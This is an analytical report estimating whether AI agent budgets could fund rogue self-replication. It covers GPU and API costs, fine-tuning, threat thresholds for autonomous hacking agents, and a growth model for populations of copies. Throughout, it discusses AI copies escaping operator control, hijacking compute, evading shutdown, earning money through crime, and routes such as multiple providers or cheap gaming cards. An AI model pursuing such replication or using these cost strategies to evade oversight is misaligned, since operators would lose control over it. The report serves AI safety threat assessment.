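# Whether useful AI agent budgets already exceed the compute needed for dangerous self-replication

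## What is being compared: agent budgets and the cost of a rogue copy

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out through software tools, with little or no supervision. The money and computing capacity that agents need for their work could also keep a copy of an AI model running outside its operator's control, which safety researchers call rogue replication. An agent's budget for a single task can already be enough to run a small model for days. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test built on unsolved problems in mathematics, an agent may spend up to $300 on each problem. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues ran a complete, self-contained copy of a small AI model on a single Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that they estimate rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, $300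 would keep the copy running for 150 to 300 hours, or about six to twelve days.

The mathematics agent's $300 budget does not mean it could have paid for such a copy. Epoch AI runs the agent in a container, a sealed-off environment on a server, with no network access. The agent uses its budget on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, which Epoch AI counts at the developer's list price. It never holds money that it could pay to a rental company. An agent with a payment card could rent the hardware, but it would have to pay again within two weeks. A single copy that runs for twelve days is also a much smaller problem than one that earns its own rent, or than a population of copies that grows faster than anyone can shut it down. Whether agent budgets exceed the cost of dangerous self-replication therefore depends on what form the budget takes and how much the copy has to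 achieve.

### Models, agents and the two kinds of copy

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training produces. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model that copied itself in the experiments of Air and colleagues, take up about 119 gigabytes. Running a model on an input to get an output is called inference. Every answer requires inference, so a model costs money for as long as it is in use, and one of this size normally needs one or more GPUs with enough memory to hold its weights. The rest of an agent is ordinary software, called the harness, which passes the model's output to tools such as a command line and feeds the results back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects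 on the systems they connect to.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of a finished model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) classes it as a process rather than part of the model, and notes that some methods, such as low-rank adaptation, freeze the original weights and train a separate adapter that attaches to them. Fine-tuning matters here because it can remove a model's safety training, as Air and colleagues point out. It might also make a model better at replicating, though they did not try this. Spending on fine-tuning stops when the training ends, whereas inference costs money for as long as the copy runs.

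Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model's weights stay with its developer and everyone else uses the model through a paid interface, or API. Whether a model is open or closed therefore determines what a copy has to carry with it.

A self-hosted copy carries its own weights and runs them on hardware it can use. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) define self-replication as an agent deploying, without human supervision, a complete working replica by copying its weights, application code and runtime environment to other machines. Air and colleagues add the prompt, since the replica also needs its instructions. Once such a copy is in place, no model provider can cut it off, so somebody has to find the hardware and stop it there.

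An API-dependent copy consists of the agent's program, instructions and memory, and it keeps buying its model's answers from a provider. It needs no GPU, only a modest server and a working account, and it can use the best closed model on sale. But it depends on a company that can see its requests and close its account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of copy in its analysis of agents that finance themselves, and points to services that already sell model access for cryptocurrency, so the buyer needs no bank account.

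An agent built on a closed model cannot make a self-hosted copy of itself unless it first obtains the weights from its developer's servers. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, which have no means of transferring their own weights, the agents installed the Qwen weights on the target machine instead. The copy is then a different model, usually a weaker one, working under whatever instructions came with it. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. That lag is a handicap, but it offers little reassurance because closed models could already do a lot a year ago.

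An additional instance of an agent is a rogue copy only when it runs where the operator has no authority or does not know to look. Zhang and colleagues had agents keep an online service fast on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers managed together to run many containers. The proper response to a surge in traffic was to start more replicas, and they measured how often an agent started more than the task required. A surplus replica wastes the operator's money, but it is not rogue, because it runs on the operator's machines and the operator can delete it.

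### What an agent budget contains

An agent budget covers everything an agent may use for its task: money, tokens, CPUs, GPUs, storage, network traffic and time. Adding these up as a single dollar figure would be misleading, because an agent often cannot exchange the other resources for money.

API credit buys tokens from one provider. It cannot rent a GPU unless that provider also sells computing capacity through the same account and the account's owner allows the agent to order it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) accurately calls the $300 an "inference budget". Other parts of a budget have similar limits. An agent with several GPUs but no outside connection can run a large model but cannot send 119 gigabytes of weights anywhere. An agent with a fast connection but little storage has nowhere to put them. A time limit ends the agent's own session but does not affect a server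 the agent rented elsewhere during that session.

Cash is the closest thing to a universal resource, but it cannot always get an agent a GPU. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand rental capacity for every type of GPU was sold out in early 2026, and that customers who held capacity would not give it up despite higher prices. Software also has trouble using ordinary banks because it has no legal identity of its own, so Qu and colleagues expect agents without a sponsor to rely on cryptocurrency and the still small number of cloud services that accept it.

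Which of these limits matter depends on the kind of copy. An API-dependent copy runs on API credit, which is useless to a self-hosted copy. If an agent can pass its access key to a program on another machine, that program can spend the same credit without needing a GPU. Giving an agent tokens but no hardware therefore makes self-hosted copies much harder, but API-dependent copies remain possible unless the operator also closes the network or restricts the key to approved machines.

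Operators limit the resources agents use with caps, alerts and quotas. A cap is a limit that the platform enforces by stopping work when the agent reaches it. An alert only reports the spending and leaves a person to react. A quota is a cap on how much of one kind of infrastructure, such as GPUs, an account or project may hold at once. At $1 to $2 per GPU-hour (the use of one GPU for one hour), a spending cap of $300 permits one GPU for about 6 to 12 days, or a hundred GPUs for 1.5 to 3 hours. A quota of one GPU would prevent the agent from using a hundred at once, but wouldn't limit how long it could use that one.

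A spending cap also depends on the prices used to calculate spending. *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's paper behind Epoch AI's test, reports that the software counted GPT-6 Astra's tokens at the price of an older, cheaper model because OpenAI had not yet published prices for the new one. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had therefore used $545 to $572 worth of tokens. The agent's own budget display showed the same incorrect figure.

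### The copy-hour

Budgets are total amounts, but copies cost money by the hour, so comparing them requires a common unit. The copy-hour is the cost of running one copy of a given model for one hour. For a self-hosted copy, this is the number of GPUs the model needs times the rental price of a GPU-hour, plus the hourly cost of storage and network traffic. For an API-dependent copy, it is the number of tokens the copy uses in an hour times the price per token, plus the hourly rent of a small server.

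The cost of a copy-hour depends heavily on the model. The single-A100 copy costs $1 to $2 an hour. Air and colleagues needed two of Nvidia's newer H100 processors to run the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. The pair costs $5 to $8 an hour, so $300 lasts 38 to 60 hours. The mathematics test gives a rough estimate for an agent on a frontier closed model. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved one problem for $218 in 15 hours of working time and another for $247 in 16 hours, or about $15 per working hour. An API-dependent copy would cost far less if it idled most of the day or used a cheaper model. Qu and colleagues mention MiniMax M2.5, which reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations.

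The hourly cost of running a copy also changes with GPU rental prices. Between January and October, the rent of an H100 rose by 54% and that of an A100 by only 9%, according to Ornn Data figures in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions and was advertised at a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Two H100s at those prices cost $5.48 to $7.06 an hour, which is still within the range Air and colleagues published in May 2026.

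Whatever unit is used to compare them, solving a research problem has a one-time cost, while running a copy has a recurring one. GPT-6 Astra's proof cost $247 in total. At $1 to $2 an hour, a copy costs roughly $730 to $1,460 a month, or $8,760 to $17,520 a year. A budget *B* can run *N* copies for *B* / (*N* × *c*) hours, where *c* is the hourly price of one copy. If an agent has a fixed budget, doubling the number of copies therefore halves the time they can run, unless the copies find resources of their own.

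### Three grades of outcome

The least demanding outcome is one working copy. Air and colleagues count a replication as successful when the replica answers inference requests, so by that standard the cost is that of setting up the copy and running it for its first hour. A $300 budget exceeds this many times over, provided the agent can use it to get the right hardware.

A lasting operation is a copy that keeps its hardware and pays or otherwise secures its running costs after the original budget ends. For a copy that pays, Qu and colleagues set a break-even condition: over a chosen period, expected revenue must at least equal the total cost of inference, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. They call an agent that falls short of this "sponsor-bound", because it stops when the sponsor shuts down the process or revokes its credentials. An agent can be sponsor-bound even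 with a large budget. A copy hidden inside a company's monthly cloud allowance might run for years, but it would stop when the company's money did. The other way to secure running costs is to hijack compute, which means using hardware without its owner's permission. This costs the agent's budget nothing, but the copy's survival then depends on whether the owner notices.

For a population of copies to grow, copies must obtain resources for further copies faster than copies are lost. Qu and colleagues give a closely related condition for a line of copies to persist as people shut some of them down, which is that new copies must start faster than others disappear. Breaking even is not enough to meet either condition. Suppose, as an invented example, that a copy costs $1.50 an hour to run, earns $2.00 an hour, and needs $30 to start another copy. Its surplus of 50 cents an hour pays for a second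 copy after 60 hours. If hosting companies find and close the average copy after 40 hours, the population shrinks even though every copy makes a profit.

That condition does not depend on the starting budget. In the example, $300 would start ten copies instead of one and $30,000 would start a thousand, but both populations would die out. A larger starting budget does buy more time to find a source of income. It also buys more attempts, which matters if success is rare and a single successful copy could go on to multiply. But it cannot make up for copies that disappear faster than they reproduce. So a $300 agent budget can exceed the cost of one working copy even when $30,000 would not produce a growing population.

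## Price calculations: what it costs to run or fine-tune a copy

With $300, someone could run a small model for a week or more, but might be able to rent the hardware that the largest closed models need for only an hour or two. Most of that difference comes from how much memory the models need. A GPU works quickly only on weights stored in its own memory, so a larger model needs more GPUs, and the renter pays for every hour whether or not the copy uses them fully.

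### How much memory a copy needs

The memory that a running model takes up is

*M* = *P* × *b* + *W*

where *P* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bytes that store each parameter, and *W* is working memory. At 16 bits, a common precision for released models, each parameter takes 2 bytes. Quantization, which means rounding the parameters so that they take up less space, reduces this to 1 byte at 8 bits or half a byte at 4 bits. A billion parameters therefore take 2 gigabytes, 1 gigabyte or half a gigabyte.

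Working memory consists mostly of the key-value cache, a record of every token the model has read or written in its current session. In a standard design, each token adds 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. A hypothetical model with 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, stored at 2 bytes per number, needs about 0.26 MB per token, so a session of 100,000 tokens fills 26 GB. Many recent models have designs that shrink the cache, but agents tend to have long sessions. Epoch AI's index for comparing AI chips assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens already in the cache, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), which would take 69 GB in the hypothetical model.

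The smallest model worth pricing is Qwen3.6-27B, which Air and colleagues ran on one A100 with 80 GB of memory. Its 27 billion parameters take 54 GB at 16 bits, leaving 26 GB of working memory. Their 122-billion-parameter model would take 244 GB at 16 bits and need at least four of these GPUs. But the weights it copied took up only 119 GB, about one byte per parameter, so they fit on two H100s (160 GB in total) with about 40 GB free.

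Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they would take 2,100 GB, but at 4 bits they take about 525 GB and fit on eight 80 GB GPUs, the usual number in one AI server. That leaves 115 GB for working memory.

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their sizes, so any figure for them is a guess. If one takes up 5 terabytes (10 trillion parameters at 4 bits or 5 trillion at 8 bits), it would fit on 64 GPUs with 80 GB each, in eight servers, with less than 2 GB of working memory left on each GPU. That is close to the bare minimum, and a practical setup might need a few more servers. The connections between the servers would be less of a problem. Each of the eight servers could hold an eighth of the model's layers and pass its intermediate result to the next. If that result is 32,768 one-byte numbers per token, an ordinary connection of 1 GB per second could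 carry about 30,000 tokens per second, far more than a single agent produces. But the copy would have to keep all eight servers, because losing any one of them would stop it.

Many large open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which are networks divided into parts, with only a few used for each token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters per token, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 32 billion of its trillion. This makes the models much faster to run but doesn't reduce the memory they need, since any part may be needed for the next token.

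### Rental prices

The May prices from Air and colleagues, $1 to $2 an hour for an A100 and $2.50 to $4 for an H100, still held at the end of the year. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 for an H100 on 28 November. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper from Ornn, which publishes GPU price indexes, reports that A100 rents rose 20% between March and September, but $1 to $2 is still a fair estimate after that rise. The table applies these ranges to the four sizes at 730 hours a month.

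| Model | Weights | Hardware | Cost per hour | Cost per month | What $300 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits | 54 GB | 1 A100 | $1–2 | $730–1,460 | 6–12 days |
| 122 billion, 8 bits | about 120 GB | 2 H100s | $5–8 | $3,650–5,840 | 38–60 hours |
| 1.05 trillion, 4 bits | 525 GB | 8 H100s | $20–32 | $14,600–23,400 | 9–15 hours |
| Closed model, assumed size | 5,000 GB | 64 H100s | $160–256 | $117,000–187,000 | 1.2–1.9 hours |

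How long an agent's money lasts depends almost as much on where it can rent GPUs as on which model it runs. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s for as little as $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds, and for up to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. Google Cloud listed a server with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour, so $300 would last less than three and a half hours there, compared with 27 hours for eight H100s at the cheapest marketplace price. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's price for eight H100s, reserved and paid for in advance, at $47.76 an hour. The money available under a spending cap on a company's cloud account would therefore run a rogue copy for much less time than the same sum on a marketplace.

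Rental prices vary partly because the products differ. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily GPU rental prices in 2026, treats on-demand and interruptible capacity as separate services. A provider can take back interruptible capacity at short notice. It therefore suits a copy that can save its memory elsewhere and restart, but works badly for one that needs eight servers at once.

Other hardware with enough memory for a trillion-parameter model costs about the same as the H100s in the table. The cloud company Akamai's price list, *클라우드 GPU 요금*, shows eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, with 768 GB of memory in total, for $24 an hour, or $17,520 a month, though customers have to apply for access. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports that a buyer in Beijing bid 88,000 yuan a month for each H100 server in October. At about 7 yuan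 to the dollar, that is roughly $12,600, or $2.15 per GPU-hour if each server has the usual eight GPUs.

Moving the weights adds almost nothing to these costs. Akamai charges half a cent per gigabyte for outgoing traffic beyond a customer's allowance, so sending 525 GB costs less than $3.

One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Rents for newer chips rose much faster than H100 rents during 2026. By October, B200 rents were 120% higher than in January and H200 rents 160% higher, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The H200 and B200 have much more memory than the H100, so rents rose fastest for the chips that make very large models easiest to host.

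### Checking the figures against Kimi K2

*What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates that hosting Kimi K2 on Google Cloud costs $29,000 a month at full precision, or $6,500 at lower precision. Kimi K2 is about the same size as Mistral Large 4, so these estimates should be close to the table's $14,600 to $23,400.

The higher estimate, $29,000 a month, is consistent with the table, whose figure is lower because a 4-bit model needs about half the memory of an 8-bit one. The draft also prices an 8-bit version of Kimi K2 at $40 an hour, or $29,200 a month, so both figures probably describe the same setup. At 8 bits, a trillion parameters take 1,000 GB, which is too much for eight H100s but fits on eight H200s with 141 GB each. The $40 rate works out to $5 an hour per H200. At the $6.88 that EconoTimes gives for late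 November, the same server would cost $55 an hour, or about $40,000 a month. It might cost half as much in China, where Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* describes a buyer with a monthly budget of 134,000 yuan per server, or about $19,000. So $29,000 a month is a plausible price for the 8-bit model.

The $6,500 estimate is harder to explain. For continuous use, it works out at $8.90 an hour, or $1.11 for each of eight GPUs. A100s cost that little at the bottom of Air and colleagues' price range, but the draft lists eight A100s at $20 an hour. The estimate could instead reflect part-time rental, since the draft also says a hosted model is unlikely to run 24 hours a day. Keeping a rogue copy online all the time on eight H100s would probably cost at least twice the $6,500.

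### What lower precision and slower hardware save

The draft prices three ways of running DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model with 685 billion parameters. It costs $74 an hour at full precision on eight B200s, $36 at 8 bits on eight H100s, and $20 at roughly 6 bits on eight A100s. Lower precision and older hardware thus cut the price by almost three quarters. The $36 figure is doubtful, though, because the weights take 685 GB at 8 bits and eight 80 GB H100s have only 640 GB. Part of the model would have to sit in the server's ordinary memory, which is far slower.

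Rounding the parameters discards information. Users generally notice little difference at 8 bits and a modest one at 4 bits, but models get worse quickly below that. The loss varies by model and is likely to matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's small mistakes can build up over hundreds of steps. Ornn lists quantization among the reasons two companies hosting the same open-weight model may offer different service.

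Lower precision also makes a model faster. To write one token, a GPU has to read every active parameter from its memory, so for a single session

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

The A100 reads 2.0 terabytes per second from memory and the H100 reads 3.35, according to the GPU vendor io.net's *H100 GPU Cloud Where to Rent Complete Pricing Guide for 2026*. A 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits can therefore write at most 37 tokens per second on an A100 and 62 on an H100. At 4 bits, the A100's limit rises to 148. Real speeds are lower, but a rogue copy may not need to be fast. An agent that writes half a million tokens a day averages fewer than six per second.

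This makes cheap hardware attractive for a copy that doesn't need to run fast. At 4 bits, a 27-billion-parameter model takes 13.5 GB and fits on a 24 GB card with about 10 GB to spare. One such card, Nvidia's L4, costs $500 a month on Google Cloud according to the draft. On 3 December, the price aggregator *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed an RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB, at $0.17 an hour, or about $124 a month. It also listed a machine with four of these cards at $0.65 an hour, or $475 a month. That machine has enough memory for the 122-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Running that model at 8 bits on two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour. The RTX 3090 prices are the cheapest marketplace offers, which can disappear at any time. Air and colleagues did not test whether the model can still replicate at 4 bits on gaming cards.

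Older hardware can cost less per token. Ornn calculated the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, a sparse open-weight model from OpenAI, on rented GPUs at full capacity. A million output tokens cost $0.12 on an A100 and $0.27 on the newer H100. The measurements came from different software setups, so some of the difference may not be due to the hardware.

A lone copy would cost far more per token, because such low prices depend on a GPU answering many requests at once and reading the weights a single time for all of them. An A100 at $1.50 an hour costs $36 a day, so an agent that writes half a million tokens a day would cost $72 per million tokens, hundreds of times what Ornn calculated. Newer chips widen this gap, because a company with thousands of customers can use their extra capacity, while a single copy would leave most of the chip idle. Epoch AI estimates that one GB300 can handle eight times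 as much agent work as an H200, although a test with the newer Kimi K3 model reached only about half the predicted rate for the GB300. The closely related B300 rents for $10.85 an hour, just 58% more than an H200.

### What an API-dependent copy costs

An API-dependent copy shares in those savings because its provider runs many customers' requests on the same hardware. Its cost depends on how much it reads and writes. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps a day. If each step involves reading 40,000 tokens of instructions, notes and earlier results and writing 1,000 tokens, the agent uses 20 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens a day. The next table shows what this costs at the early 2026 rates in the Hugging Face draft.

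| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per day | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Mini" model | $0.25 / $2 | $6 | $183 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.56 / $1.68 | $12 | $366 |
| Kimi K2 | $0.60 / $2.50 | $13 | $403 |
| OpenAI's "Chat" model | $1.75 / $14 | $42 | $1,278 |
| Claude Opus | $5 / $25 | $113 | $3,422 |
| OpenAI's "Pro" model | $21 / $168 | $504 | $15,330 |

The copy also needs a small server, which usually costs no more than about $20 a month. The table may overstate the cost of input, because an agent rereads much of the same text at every step and providers often charge less for repeated input. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal rate for nine tenths of the input, the Claude Opus copy would cost about $960 a month instead of $3,422.

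Token prices have also fallen since then. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that they were down nearly 60% since May, while customers renewing rentals of older GPUs agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes the same split between token prices and GPU rents over the year. A copy that depends on an API has therefore become cheaper to run, while many self-hosted copies have become more expensive. Not every model costs 60% less, however. At the roughly $15 per working hour that GPT-6 Astra cost in Epoch AI's mathematics test, running an agent nonstop would cost about $11,000 a month.

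Running Kimi K2 independently of a provider costs much more than using it through an API. The agent in this example would spend about $13 a day on the API, while eight H100s running a 4-bit version of the model would cost $480 to $768 a day. API costs also rise and fall with the agent's activity, so a copy using the API could stay idle for weeks and pay only for its small server. A self-hosted copy would have to keep paying for its GPUs while idle or give them up.

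An API-dependent copy built on an open-weight model can use more than one provider. Ornn reports that in September 2026, several popular open models each had 18 to 22 providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. If one provider closes the copy's account, the copy can try to open an account with another and keep using the same model. A copy built on a closed model has fewer alternatives, because only the developer and its authorised partners can sell access.

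### What fine-tuning costs

A common rule for the computation that training requires is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to work out how each parameter should change. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, the equivalent of perhaps a hundred books, takes 6 × 27 billion × 10 million, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. If it achieves 40% of that, the job takes a little over an hour and costs $3 to $5.

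Memory is usually the bigger obstacle. Full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which it should change) and 12 for the optimiser, the part of the training software that keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore needs 432 GB, not counting working memory. That requires at least six GPUs, and in practice a server with eight, even though one GPU could do the computation in about an hour.

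The mismatch is far greater for a mixture-of-experts model. Fine-tuning Kimi K2 on the same 10 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, because only 32 billion parameters are active at a time. One H100 could perform them in under an hour and a half. But all trillion parameters have to be in memory, and at 16 bytes each they take up 16 terabytes, which would fill two hundred 80 GB GPUs. In principle, those GPUs could finish the computation in less than half a minute. A quota on the number of GPUs would stop this kind of training even if the agent could easily afford it.

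Adapter training greatly reduces the memory requirement. The original parameters stay frozen, so they need no gradients or optimiser data, and only the adapter takes up 16 bytes per parameter. An adapter 1% of the size of a 27-billion-parameter model has 270 million parameters and needs about 4.3 GB. With the base model at 16 bits, the total is 58 GB, which fits on one 80 GB GPU if the training examples are short enough. With the base model at 4 bits, as in a method called QLoRA, the total is about 18 GB and may fit on a gaming card. Computation also falls by about a third, because the training software doesn't have to calculate changes to the frozen parameters. The finished adapter takes up only about half a gigabyte at 16 bits, so a copy moving to a new machine can transfer just the adapter and download the public weights there.

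Suitable hardware is cheap to rent by the hour. GMI Cloud's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent NVIDIA H100 GPUs* recommends the slower PCIe version of the H100 for adapter training, at $2.00 an hour, billed by the minute. Some developers also fine-tune their closed models for customers, but the fine-tuned weights stay on the developer's servers, so a self-hosted copy cannot use them.

The Hugging Face draft gives a much higher figure for fine-tuning, on the order of $10,000. At $2.95 an hour, that would buy about 3,400 H100-hours, enough to train a 27-billion-parameter model on roughly 30 billion tokens. The draft's figure is for commercial projects, which may use far more data, while the estimate of a few dollars assumes that the data already exists and the first attempt works. An agent that had to prepare its own examples and test several versions would spend more, but it could make dozens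 of one-hour attempts for less than $300.

### Whether a rogue agent could host a strong model

Some writers on AI risk doubt that a rogue agent could afford to host one of the strongest open-weight models. A model with about a trillion parameters costs $14,600 to $23,400 a month to host, so the agent would have to earn $20 to $32 an hour just to pay for its GPUs. It would be competing with companies that can buy the same model's answers for around $400 a month. The GPU market is also tight. Ornn found that the share of on-demand A100 capacity in use rose from 74% in March to 90% in September. Hosting such a model is technically demanding, and the agent would have to set it up again each time it lost its server. The best models also keep getting larger, so staying competitive could cost more even if GPUs became cheaper.

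Air and colleagues reply that these barriers are not fixed. Smaller models are improving quickly, and an agent could switch to one of them, use cheaper software to run its model, or train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). In their own tests, the 27-billion-parameter model replicated more often than the 122-billion-parameter one. If a model that runs on a single A100 or a gaming card is good enough, the relevant price is $124 to $1,460 a month per copy, rather than the price of hosting a trillion-parameter model.

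Sceptics reply that a small model's yearly improvement helps a rogue copy make money only if the model gains on its competitors, which are improving too. An AI agent that could write decent software would have earned a lot when no other program could do it, but it earns very little once any business can hire a better agent for a few dollars.

Which side is right depends on how the copy gets its resources. If it has to sell its work, the argument about competition is persuasive, and a lasting operation built on a very large self-hosted model looks unlikely at present. The argument is much weaker if the copy runs on someone else's cloud budget or on hijacked compute, because it then doesn't have to outbid or outsell anyone. It only has to keep its server running and avoid discovery, though better security tools may make that harder over time.

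A copy could run a small model on a cheap GPU and buy answers from a stronger one when a task requires it. The sceptics' argument also overlooks this option, because it assumes that a copy must either host a strong model or make do with a weak one. If the provider closed the account, the small model would still be running and could look for another provider. At the prices above, the small model would cost $124 to $500 a month, and each $100 spent on Kimi K2, the stronger model, would pay for about a week of its work.

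## Threat analyses: how many copies make replication dangerous

Researchers have not agreed on how many copies would make a rogue agent dangerous. The number depends on what each copy can do, since thousands of copies that send spam may do less harm than one that can shut down a fuel pipeline. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found that AI companies' safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The report warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices, but its summary gives no figure for how much money or computing capacity would be significant.

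### What one capable operation needs

More specific figures come from research on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), hypothetical AI systems that could run a hacking campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. To count as a HACCA, a system would have to match ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation. This is the middle level of a five-level RAND scale, and about the level of the criminals who attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021. The two levels below it are an amateur who spends up to $1,000 over several days and a lone professional who spends up to $10,000 over several weeks.

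Researchers expect the first HACCAs to need tens to hundreds of H100s, plus a virtual machine (a rented share of a server) for each human worker they replace. They think criminal groups could more easily run one if it needed only about 50 to 200 H100s. At $2.50 to $4 per GPU-hour, renting that many would cost $125 to $800 an hour, or about $91,000 to $584,000 a month, so a budget of $1 million would last between seven weeks and eleven months. The hardware estimates assume a model with 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. At that rate, an operation that first required 200 H100s would require only 7 to 25 three years later.

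An operation of this size might run a hundred agents on one copy of the model's weights, because a group of GPUs can answer many agents' requests at once. Adding agents speeds up work that can be done in parallel, such as searching for vulnerable computers, but doesn't help much with a long break-in where each step depends on the last. Extra copies of the weights mainly help the operation survive a shutdown, but defenders who find one can study it for weaknesses that all the others share. A dangerous operation could therefore have very few self-hosted copies, so counting them would be a poor way to judge the threat.

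### Income, replacement hardware and shutdown

A rogue operation without a sponsor has to fund itself, and there is little evidence that agents can earn enough legally. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would cover a week of running MiniMax M2.5 at the reported $1 an hour ($168), but not a week on an A100 at $1.50 an hour ($252). They don't say what the blogging agent cost to run, or whether it kept earning at that rate.

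They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of whether agents can complete whole freelance projects, in which even leading agents had low success rates, such as 2.5%. That result predates the current models. An agent also doesn't have to be good at most jobs to support itself. Qu and colleagues point out that it could rely on one narrow kind of work, or work only when doing so is profitable. It could also receive donations. The investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media following, although its novelty as performance art probably helped.

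Crime could pay much more. In one experiment, AI-written phishing messages aimed at particular people worked as well as those of human experts at a thirtieth of the cost. A $50,000 theft would pay for 83 days of running a trillion-parameter copy at $600 a day. The thief still has to move the money without anyone freezing or tracing it, which gets harder as the sums grow. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent set up only to earn money might drift into crime because it pays better. They expect safety training to make this less likely but not to rule it out.

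Even a profitable agent can disappear if its hosting company closes its only server. To survive, it has to be able to find a new server and move its memory, instructions and the keys to its money there. Large cloud companies check customers' identities, and agents have so far struggled to get past those checks. The smaller providers that accept cryptocurrency have less capacity, and one of them advertises only hundreds of H100s. That might be enough for one HACCA, but not for a large population of them. Stolen cloud accounts could provide much more capacity, but cloud companies look for changes such as a sudden jump in an account's GPU use.

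To survive a shutdown, an operation with large weights would also have to make backups before anyone raises the alarm, because copying a terabyte to several new servers takes time and creates conspicuous traffic. It would be harder to shut down if it built its own data centres, but each site could cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. It would also need people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report the operation.

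Defenders have to find every copy, often in several countries, because a single surviving copy can restart the others. Some large botnets (networks of hijacked computers) have lasted for years despite repeated police action. Researchers who study HACCAs think authorities might keep a rogue population small without eliminating it, much as they do with cybercriminals. Early HACCAs, though, could run out of money or computing capacity before doing much damage.

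### A simple growth model

Suppose each copy earns *y* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run, and that starting a new copy costs *s*. If nobody shuts copies down, the population lasts as long as *y* is at least *c*. It grows by saving the difference, which pays for a new copy after

*T* = *s* / (*y* − *c*) days

If the copies pool their savings and the average copy survives for *L* days, the population grows when *L* is longer than *T*. To keep its numbers steady, each copy has to earn

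*y* = *c* + *s* / *L*

The last term is the daily cost of replacing lost copies. Each copy has to earn this much above break-even to make up for shutdowns, so the term is the difference between Qu and colleagues' break-even condition and their condition for persistence.

The table compares a cheap model with an expensive one. The running costs are based on rents from the previous section, while the income, the cost of a new copy and the average life are assumptions. A new copy costs four days' rent in both cases, which leaves some room for failed attempts.

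| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Size and hardware | 27 billion parameters, one A100 at $1.50 an hour | 1.05 trillion parameters, eight H100s at $25 an hour in total |
| Running cost, *c* | $36 a day | $600 a day |
| Income, *y* (assumed) | $48 a day | $700 a day |
| Cost of a new copy, *s* (assumed) | $144 | $2,400 |
| Time to save for a new copy, *T* | 12 days | 24 days |
| Average life of a copy, *L* (assumed) | 18 days | 18 days |
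| Income needed to keep numbers steady | $44 a day | $733 a day |
| Result | Doubles every 25 days | Halves every 50 days |

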